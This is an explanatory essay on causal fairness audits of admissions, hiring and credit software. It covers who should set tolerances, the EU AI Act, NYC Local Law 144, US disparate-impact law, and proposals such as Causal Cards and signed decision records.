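Outside auditors understand what the numbers mean and have less to gain from a favourable verdict. But the firm they audit usually pays them, and nobody has given them the authority to decide how much discrimination a society should accept. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. They agree that auditors should not replace legislators, regulators, courts or affected communities.

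Some researchers would let subject experts decide which causal pathways are unfair. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, suggest that experts correct a graph drawn by an algorithm and also sort the mediators into "explaining" variables, which justify a difference between groups, and "proxy" variables, which do not. In their hiring example, a record of community service is an explaining variable that can justify a gap between applicants with different political beliefs, while a home address is a proxy.

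They add in a footnote that a path with several mediators is acceptable if at least one of them is an explaining variable. Suppose that group membership affects where children live, which affects their schools and then their grades. If grades are an explaining variable, the whole path counts as acceptable, however bad the schools are. An education expert has no special authority to decide that the effect of bad schools is acceptable.

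Regulators have legal authority and can hold every lender or employer to the same limit. But a new government can reverse their policies, and they may not have the staff to enforce them.

Courts hear both sides, give reasons and can order a remedy. However, they usually act only after somebody complains, and they may not have to settle the causal question, as the Harvard case showed. They also depend on the evidence the parties can get. Binkyte and colleagues cite a New Jersey case about DNA-matching software, in which reverse-engineering the program could have taken up to eight and a half years.

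Legislatures have the strongest democratic claim to decide, but they often agree only on general words. Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, requires some practices to be "job related" and consistent with "business necessity" but defines neither phrase. A majority of legislators might also choose a tolerance for unfairness that suits the majority of voters.

The people the software scores have the most to lose, and they may know about pathways that nobody has recorded. But their interests conflict. If the school has a fixed number of places, a correction that admits more of group 0 admits fewer of group 1. Somebody also has to choose who speaks for each group.

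Different bodies can make different decisions. Pathways and tolerances affect every applicant, so there is a good case for a legislature or regulator to set them after consulting the people affected, with courts to hear challenges. A firm could still choose a stricter limit, but it should do so before it sees the breaking point. Otherwise, it could pick a limit it knows it will pass.

### What people say when researchers ask them

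Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested whether ordinary people could audit government software. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website for survey participants, and showed them a short video about AI bias. They excluded anyone who then answered either of two questions about bias wrongly. The rest saw a worked example in which a fictional social worker assessed a hiring system. Each participant then assessed up to three of 13 systems, such as one that allocates public housing.

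Participants rated the risk of a mistake higher for the system that detects immigration fraud (4.33 on a scale from 1 to 5) than for the one that optimises renewable energy (3.20). About 82% of responses named at least one group that the researchers thought the system might harm, but on average participants named only about half of those groups. They often missed age and gender.

The study also compared participants' ratings with "expert-coded" ratings of how severe the harm could be, which the researchers had produced themselves. A one-point increase in the researchers' severity rating went with an increase of only 0.14 points in participants' ratings, so the two sets of ratings rose together but did not match closely.

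Most participants wanted software to take people's circumstances into account. Only 16% agreed that it should use nothing but objective data, and 79% wanted it to consider people's backgrounds in order to address past inequalities. Although 90% said AI should consider people's needs and well-being, about half said algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider needs or well-being. If everyone answered both questions, at least 39% agreed with both statements, which suggests that the wording had a large effect.

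Jackson and colleagues conclude that participants applied their values consistently while adapting to each situation. About 37% of the variation in risk ratings came from stable differences between people, which supports the claim of consistency. Age, gender, income and minority status did not clearly predict the ratings, although a study of 110 people could easily miss a modest effect. The researchers acknowledge that Eric's concern with housing and jobs may have encouraged participants to think about inequality, and that participants had no personal stake in the systems.

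This is reasonable evidence that members of the public can help identify who might be harmed. It provides little evidence about whether they could set a tolerance, because nobody asked them how much unfairness was too much or which causal pathways were acceptable.

An earlier survey is closer to the question about pathways. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people which facts software should use when predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They also asked about each fact's properties, such as whether it was relevant, whether people could control it and whether it resulted from membership of a protected group. From the answers about properties, they could predict more than 85% of people's judgements about fairness. People disagreed considerably, but some of the properties are factual, so better evidence might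 resolve part of the disagreement.

People may also prefer a different definition of fairness. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that demographic parity matched participants' choices best in two scenarios, even after the researchers had explained more complicated definitions. An auditor who asks the public how much CFU they would tolerate has already chosen the definition of fairness for them.

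If the public chose the tolerance, somebody would have to combine their answers. Suppose three representatives propose limits of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.25. The median is 0.04 and the average is 0.103. If the expert's upper limit for p is 0.3, CFU could be as high as 0.099, so the school would pass under the average but might fail under the median.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws leave these decisions open. This was the position in December 2026:

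| Law | Sets a limit on unfairness? | Requires causal evidence? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | Usually the provider first, with oversight by national authorities |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | No | Nobody. An auditor calculates the figures and the employer publishes a summary |
| Title VII, disparate impact | No, but federal guidelines have a rule of thumb | Yes, that the employer's practice causes the gap | A court |

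### The EU AI Act

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit. Providers will also have to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. For most of these systems, they will carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they will be the first to decide how much unfairness to accept.

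These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for systems used in employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028. EU equality law already prohibits discrimination in areas such as employment, whether or not an employer uses AI.

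The amendment also makes some audits easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and auditors can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

Some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, identify the groups affected, and plan how to reduce harm and provide redress. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages the participation of those groups only "where appropriate". They want participation to be mandatory for consequential public uses, with affected communities able to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it.

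### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit, as Mayuga (2025), the head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council.

The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If our law school were an employer that selected 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, it would report a ratio of 0.6 for group 0. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under other laws. The ratio also gives no information about why the rates differ.

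In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. A violation here means breaking the rules about audits and notices, so these figures do not show how many hiring tools were unfair.

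### Disparate impact in the United States

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact. An employer can be liable for disparate impact if it uses an apparently neutral practice that harms one group more than another without enough justification. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by lawyers in the Justice Department, describes three steps:

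1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Title VII does not say how large the impact must be. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 usually treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer with Berkeley's 1973 admission rates of 35% and 44% would be just below this threshold, with a ratio of 0.795, even if the gap disappeared after adjusting for department. The rates of 36% and 44% in the earlier interview example give a ratio of 0.82, which is just above the threshold, even if biased interviewers caused the whole gap.

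The word "causes" in the first step refers to the effects of the *practice*, not to the arrows in the law school's graph. Counterfactual fairness, by contrast, concerns the effects of the protected attribute. If an employer used the score G + 2L, the gap between the groups' averages would be 0.70 within-group standard deviations. If it used grades alone, the gap would be 0.50. An auditor can calculate both figures from the records without knowing whether tutoring exists.

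Counterfactual fairness is closer to disparate treatment, which is about decisions made "because of" a protected attribute. Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, argues that causal methods could help to distinguish legally between using race to worsen a disparity and using it to remove one. Such corrections are legally risky at present. The law school could make its test score path-specifically fair by replacing L with L − 0.4A, but since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. An employer that found the same problem through a causal audit therefore could not fix it this way.

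### What changed after April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program says the order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include such liability. On 15 September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

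The order has affected employers and universities differently. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact. Universities that receive federal money are also subject to Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin. Federal agencies, not Congress, wrote its disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department removed its rules in December 2025, and several other agencies followed, including the U.S. Department of Education. The National Law Review notes that the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals couldn't sue under the Justice Department's Title VI rules, so enforcement had depended on the government. A US law school's admissions score can still lead to a federal claim of intentional race discrimination, but those agencies no longer treat a racial disparity as a violation in itself.

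In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

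The 1978 guidelines expect an employer to validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact. The Office would instead presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job related, and would let employers defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. In a causal audit, the path through a test would then be permitted unless the test was irrational or arbitrary, or the worker could prove that an equally effective alternative had less adverse impact.

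The Office would also require "robust causality", a phrase from a 2015 Supreme Court case about housing. Workers would have to show that the employer's practice, rather than external factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. If unequal schooling counted as an external factor, a worker might need a causal model of how people got their qualifications, which would rest on untestable assumptions. But that reading would be hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court ruled against the company even though unequal schooling helped explain why fewer Black workers had diplomas.

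The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the opinion does not bind courts or amend Title VII. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in future cases (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The four-fifths rule may not last much longer, since a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

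States can still make their own rules. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The executive order also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, so some of these rules may be challenged in court.

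## Recording the assumptions and limiting what an audit may claim

Once the experts have given their estimates and somebody has set the tolerance, the law school will want to announce a result. The statement "Our admissions score is fair" would leave out the unrecorded tutoring, the decision to permit the path through grades and the limit of 0.04. Two proposals from 2026 address this. One would restrict what an institution can claim based on a causal model. The other would require a firm to publish its causal model before it uses the software, so that it can't pick a more convenient one later.

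### Matching the claim to the evidence

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, are concerned with what happens to a causal finding after it leaves the analysts. In a research paper, a causal graph is a hypothesis. In a company's compliance report, the same graph can become the reason for leaving a disparity alone. They call this influence causal authority, and argue that it should never exceed what the evidence supports. They set four requirements:

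1. Disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion. For the law school, these would include tutoring.
2. Keep the claim open to challenge if defensible models disagree about it. Analysts can rule out implausible models, but they have to say why.
3. Accept "unresolved" as a result. The analysts should explain what is unresolved, why it matters and what evidence might settle it.
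4. Keep the claim and the response in proportion to the evidence and the stakes. If the possible harm is serious, doubt can be a reason to take precautions.

An institution can go ahead despite the doubt, as long as it doesn't describe the evidence as stronger than it was.

To keep these qualifications attached to a finding, Zanna and colleagues propose a form called a Causal Card, which has six fields. The law school might fill one in like this:

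| Field | Law school's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Admissions. The score G + 2e_L has a CFU of at most 0.04 if the path through grades is permitted |
| Causal model | Three arrows, A → G, A → L and G → L, drawn by experts |
| Assumptions and omissions | Nothing hidden affects both grades and test scores. Group membership is unrelated to the errors. The school has no data on tutoring or family income |
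| Stability | The verdict changes if hidden causes produce a correlation of about 0.20. Experts see a 30% chance of more than that |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | Stop using the score until the school has collected data on tutoring |

A claim can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, with no numerical cut-offs between these statuses. Each status applies to one claim, not to the whole graph. If the school forbade every path and scored people on e_G + 2e_L, tutoring would not affect the verdict, as the earlier algebra showed. The school could call that claim stable with respect to tutoring, but not with respect to who applies.

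### What three algorithms allow an institution to say

Zanna and colleagues demonstrate the card on the Adult census records, where the outcome is whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They ran three of the discovery algorithms described earlier on the same variables and looked for paths of arrows leading to income.

PC's graph had a direct arrow from sex to income, along with indirect paths through marital status, working hours and other variables. GES produced a much sparser graph, with a direct path from sex but none from race. In FCI's graph, marital status was the only one of the four attributes examined (race, sex, age and marital status) with a fully directed path to income.

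A pathway can therefore be visible, absent or unresolved, and each result supports a different statement:

| Result | What an institution could say | What it could not say |
|---|---|---|
| Visible (sex, using PC) | If PC's assumptions hold, sex affects income directly and through other variables | Employers discriminate against women |
| Absent (race, using GES) | This method found no path from race to income among the recorded variables | Race does not affect income |
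| Unresolved (race, sex and age, using FCI) | This method could not establish whether these attributes affect income | These attributes are irrelevant, or there is no discrimination |

Even the permitted statements are about income in the census. They don't tell a lender or an employer whether its own software is fair.

The completed card describes the result as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because no path was fully directed in all three graphs. That standard is demanding, because FCI allows for hidden common causes and therefore often leaves an arrow undirected where PC and GES give it a direction. An undirected arrow doesn't contradict a directed one. PC and GES agree that there is a direct path from sex, and the card would be more informative if it recorded that this path depends on assuming there are no hidden common causes. An expert could then consider what those causes might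 be.

Zanna and colleagues say they have not shown the three graphs to be equally plausible, and they offer no general rule for deciding which rival models count. Without such a rule, a firm that wanted to avoid fixing a disparity could keep adding weak graphs until every claim was unresolved. Zanna and colleagues recognise that institutions may emphasise doubt when it gives them a reason to delay.

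One safeguard would be to decide in advance what happens if a claim stays unresolved. The law school's card follows the earlier rule for comparing the harms of the two possible mistakes. Nobody has yet tested whether managers who receive a Causal Card would read it differently from an ordinary audit summary.

### Publishing the graph before using the software

A lender accused of discriminating against women can reply that its software was responding to education or postcode. If it has never committed to a causal model, it can choose whichever explanation clears it. Our law school could do the same by assuming whatever hidden confounding made the effect along the forbidden path look smallest, since no one can tell from its records how much confounding there is.

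Kareem and Çeliktaş would therefore make an institution publish its graph before it deploys the software, with every path marked as permitted or forbidden. Auditors then calculate the Causal Harm Rate (CHR), which is the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along the forbidden paths only:

CHR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Ŷᵢ(a′) ≠ Ŷᵢ(a)]

Here Ŷᵢ(a) is the decision about person i when the attribute has the value a along the forbidden paths and the variables on permitted paths keep their recorded values. The bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise.

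CHR counts changed decisions, whereas CFU measures changes in scores. Suppose the law school uses its original score, G + 2L, and admits people who score above 2.5. It would still reject our applicant, so the applicant adds nothing to CHR. If somebody in the same group scored 1.9, their score would rise by 0.8 to 2.7, and the changed decision would count towards CHR.

The result therefore depends on how many people are close to the line. If half the applicants belong to each group and the errors have the distributions used earlier, CHR is about 10%. If the school raises the line to 6, it admits only about 4% of applicants and CHR falls to about 2%, below the 5% limit that Kareem and Çeliktaş use. The school then passes the audit, even though the forbidden influence halves group 0's admission rate from 2.8% to 1.4%. For selective decisions, auditors should also report the change as a share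 of the places each group receives.

### How the signed records work

Under Kareem and Çeliktaş's proposal, the institution also creates and cryptographically signs a record of every decision, called a Decision-Evidence Packet. The packet contains the person's data, the decision, the estimated contribution of each path and a description of how the decision might have differed. It also includes the time, the model's name, the policy version and a digest of the published graph. A digest is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered even slightly.

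A program then calculates a digest of each packet, combines these digests in groups of up to 32, and repeats this until a single digest is left. The institution signs that digest and links it to the previous one. If somebody later alters an old packet, the digests no longer match. An auditor can check one packet without downloading the rest. (For 10,000 packets, Kareem and Çeliktaş say this takes about three digests. With groups of 32, the standard method needs up to 31 at each of three levels, but even 93 digests take up only about three kilobytes.)

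New York's experience shows why old audit records need protecting. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 bias audits they could find under Local Law 144. Employers and auditors tended to overwrite old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. As far as they knew, the city kept no public collection, and they spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. A public archive would fix most of these problems without cryptography.

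Recording the model's name may not be enough if a firm buys its software as an online service. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose pitches were identical but whose founders differed. Of four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. A packet containing only the model's name would not have revealed this change. Auditors should at least date their results, and Facchini recommends that providers attach a version record to every response and that a change of model trigger a new audit.

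### What a signature can't prove

A signature can show that a firm hasn't changed its graph since publishing it, but not that the graph was ever right. Kareem and Çeliktaş's own simulations of credit decisions illustrate the problem:

| How the simulation treats gender | Men approved | Women approved | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intended bias | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.012 |
| Affects debt and credit score, both permitted | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.000 |
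| Directly lowers women's chances | 45.0% | 16.3% | 0.430 |
| Penalises people over 55, as a stand-in for gender | 30.6% | 20.9% | 0.386 |

Deleting the forbidden arrow from the graph in the third row cut CHR to 0.012, the same value as in the simulation with no intended bias, so an auditor could no longer use CHR to tell the two lenders apart. Adding an arrow that didn't belong changed CHR only to 0.445. In this example, then, including a doubtful forbidden arrow is safer than leaving it out. An ordinary comparison of approval rates would still have shown a disparity, because the lender approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women whichever graph it published.

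Labelling a path as permitted can hide harm just as effectively. In the second row, CHR is zero by definition, because the graph contains no forbidden path along which changing gender could have an effect. The lender would pass the audit however large the gap in approval rates. The same lender failed the unrestricted counterfactual test. Kareem and Çeliktaş call that failure a false positive, but it is one only if the lender was right to permit those paths, and the lender has an obvious interest in saying so.

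Kareem and Çeliktaş settled their two experts' disagreements using supervisory guidance and published research, then recorded a single graph. A reader of that graph wouldn't know which arrows the experts had disputed. The institution could fix this by signing a Causal Card that listed the disputed arrows and reported CHR both ways.

The evidence so far comes mostly from invented data. Kareem and Çeliktaş generated 10,000 applicants to match summary statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority and added the bias themselves, so they knew the correct causal graph, which a real lender never does. Their other test used 1,000 real German credit records, for which nobody knows the true graph.

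Some of the simulated figures are also hard to reconcile. In the third row, gender supposedly changes 43% of decisions, yet the approval gap is only 28.7 points. If the direct effect only hurts women, and the permitted paths also favour men on average, CHR can't exceed the gap. In the last row, gender doesn't affect age in the published equations, so changing somebody's gender shouldn't change the penalty for being over 55. These numbers are best treated as illustrations. The danger of deleting an arrow doesn't depend on them, because it follows from how CHR is defined.

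The signed records also depend on an honest issuer, as Kareem and Çeliktaş acknowledge. A firm could sign false data or leave out some decisions. It could also fit dozens of graphs in private and publish the most flattering one before launch.

### Letting outsiders test the graph

Publishing the graph at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute. To use it, they need access to the data.

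*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) shows what outside researchers can find when they have access to a company's data. It covers about 4.2 million job applications scored by pymetrics, whose software assesses applicants using online games. Researchers from pymetrics had previously combined all the applications and found no group below the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the combined data. When they assessed each job separately, as US guidelines do, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Their agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. This study needed no causal graph, but a similar agreement would let outsiders refit one.

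A right to propose rival graphs could work as follows. A sociologist tells the law school that grades and test scores are related because of tutoring, not because better grades raise test scores. The school, or an independent reviewer with access to its records, must rerun the audit with that model. The sociologist's model fits the data equally well, as shown earlier, but makes the forbidden part of the original score larger. The school must then either give a reason to reject the model, such as a trial showing that better grades raise test scores, or mark its claim as assumption-sensitive.

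The reviewer could require each rival model to fit the data and the known order of events. The school would then not have to respond to a flood of absurd models, such as a graph in which test scores determine a person's sex. The school should not choose the reviewer, for the reasons given earlier about expert panels.

A dispute about whether to permit the path through grades needs a different process, because refitting the model cannot settle it. The previous section gave reasons for leaving that decision to a legislature or regulator, with courts hearing challenges.

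Individual applicants need rights too. A rejected applicant could use their packet to point out that the school had recorded the wrong test score, but could hardly use it to show that the estimated effect of grades was 0.6 points too high, since that requires everyone's records. A union, a charity or a regulator might be able to challenge the estimate on behalf of many applicants.

### Whether an audit can make a bad system look respectable

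All of this assumes that auditing the software is worth doing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that such auditing does much good. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the experience as disillusioning.

Narayanan argues that harm often comes from the institution around an algorithm. Employers buy screening software partly because they don't know how to choose good employees. The software covers up that problem, and a bias audit then covers up a problem with the software, which makes the audit "a bandage for a bandage". Vendors advertise that they have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, one video-interview tool gave the candidate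 a much higher score.

A causal audit is open to the same objection. Software that gave every applicant a random score would pass, and so would the rule in the earlier table that gave everybody zero, because nobody's score would depend on their group. Narayanan similarly argues that even if COMPAS scores showed no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit.

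The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that auditors were unhappy with how HireVue, a hiring-software company, publicised an audit by the firm ORCAA. One auditor, Liz O'Sullivan, said turning the analysis into marketing material undermined the whole field.

The best reply is that auditors can study the institution as well as the software. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows candidates through Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff choose keywords, search a vendor's database and draw up shortlists for employers. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women made the shortlist 0.786 times as often as men. People aged 55 and over were missing altogether, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency kept no record of how staff chose keywords, and the vendor did not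 disclose how its matching worked. An audit of the matching software alone would have missed much of this.

Galdón-Clavell writes for Eticas, an auditing firm with a commercial interest in broader audits. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, so the audit could show where the gaps were but not what caused them.

One of Narayanan's own examples also supports the reply. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban ones. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. Measuring outcomes for each group revealed the disparity, which studying the software alone would not have done. A causal graph could include the county and the judge's response.

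Narayanan accepts that fairness metrics can be useful for diagnosis, and credits public scrutiny with some improvements, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a biased CV screener. He also says it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. He objects that a good score on a metric becomes the goal, while people still lack explanations, appeals and other protections that cost firms more.

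The reply therefore answers the charge that measuring fairness is pointless, but it doesn't stop a firm from advertising a narrow result as a broad one. Causal Cards could help if an auditor's contract required the firm to publish the card whenever it mentioned the audit. The card should also record whether anyone has independently tested that the software does its job. If nobody has, the firm could say that the auditor found no forbidden influence above the limit under the stated assumptions, but could not cite the audit as a reason to use the software.
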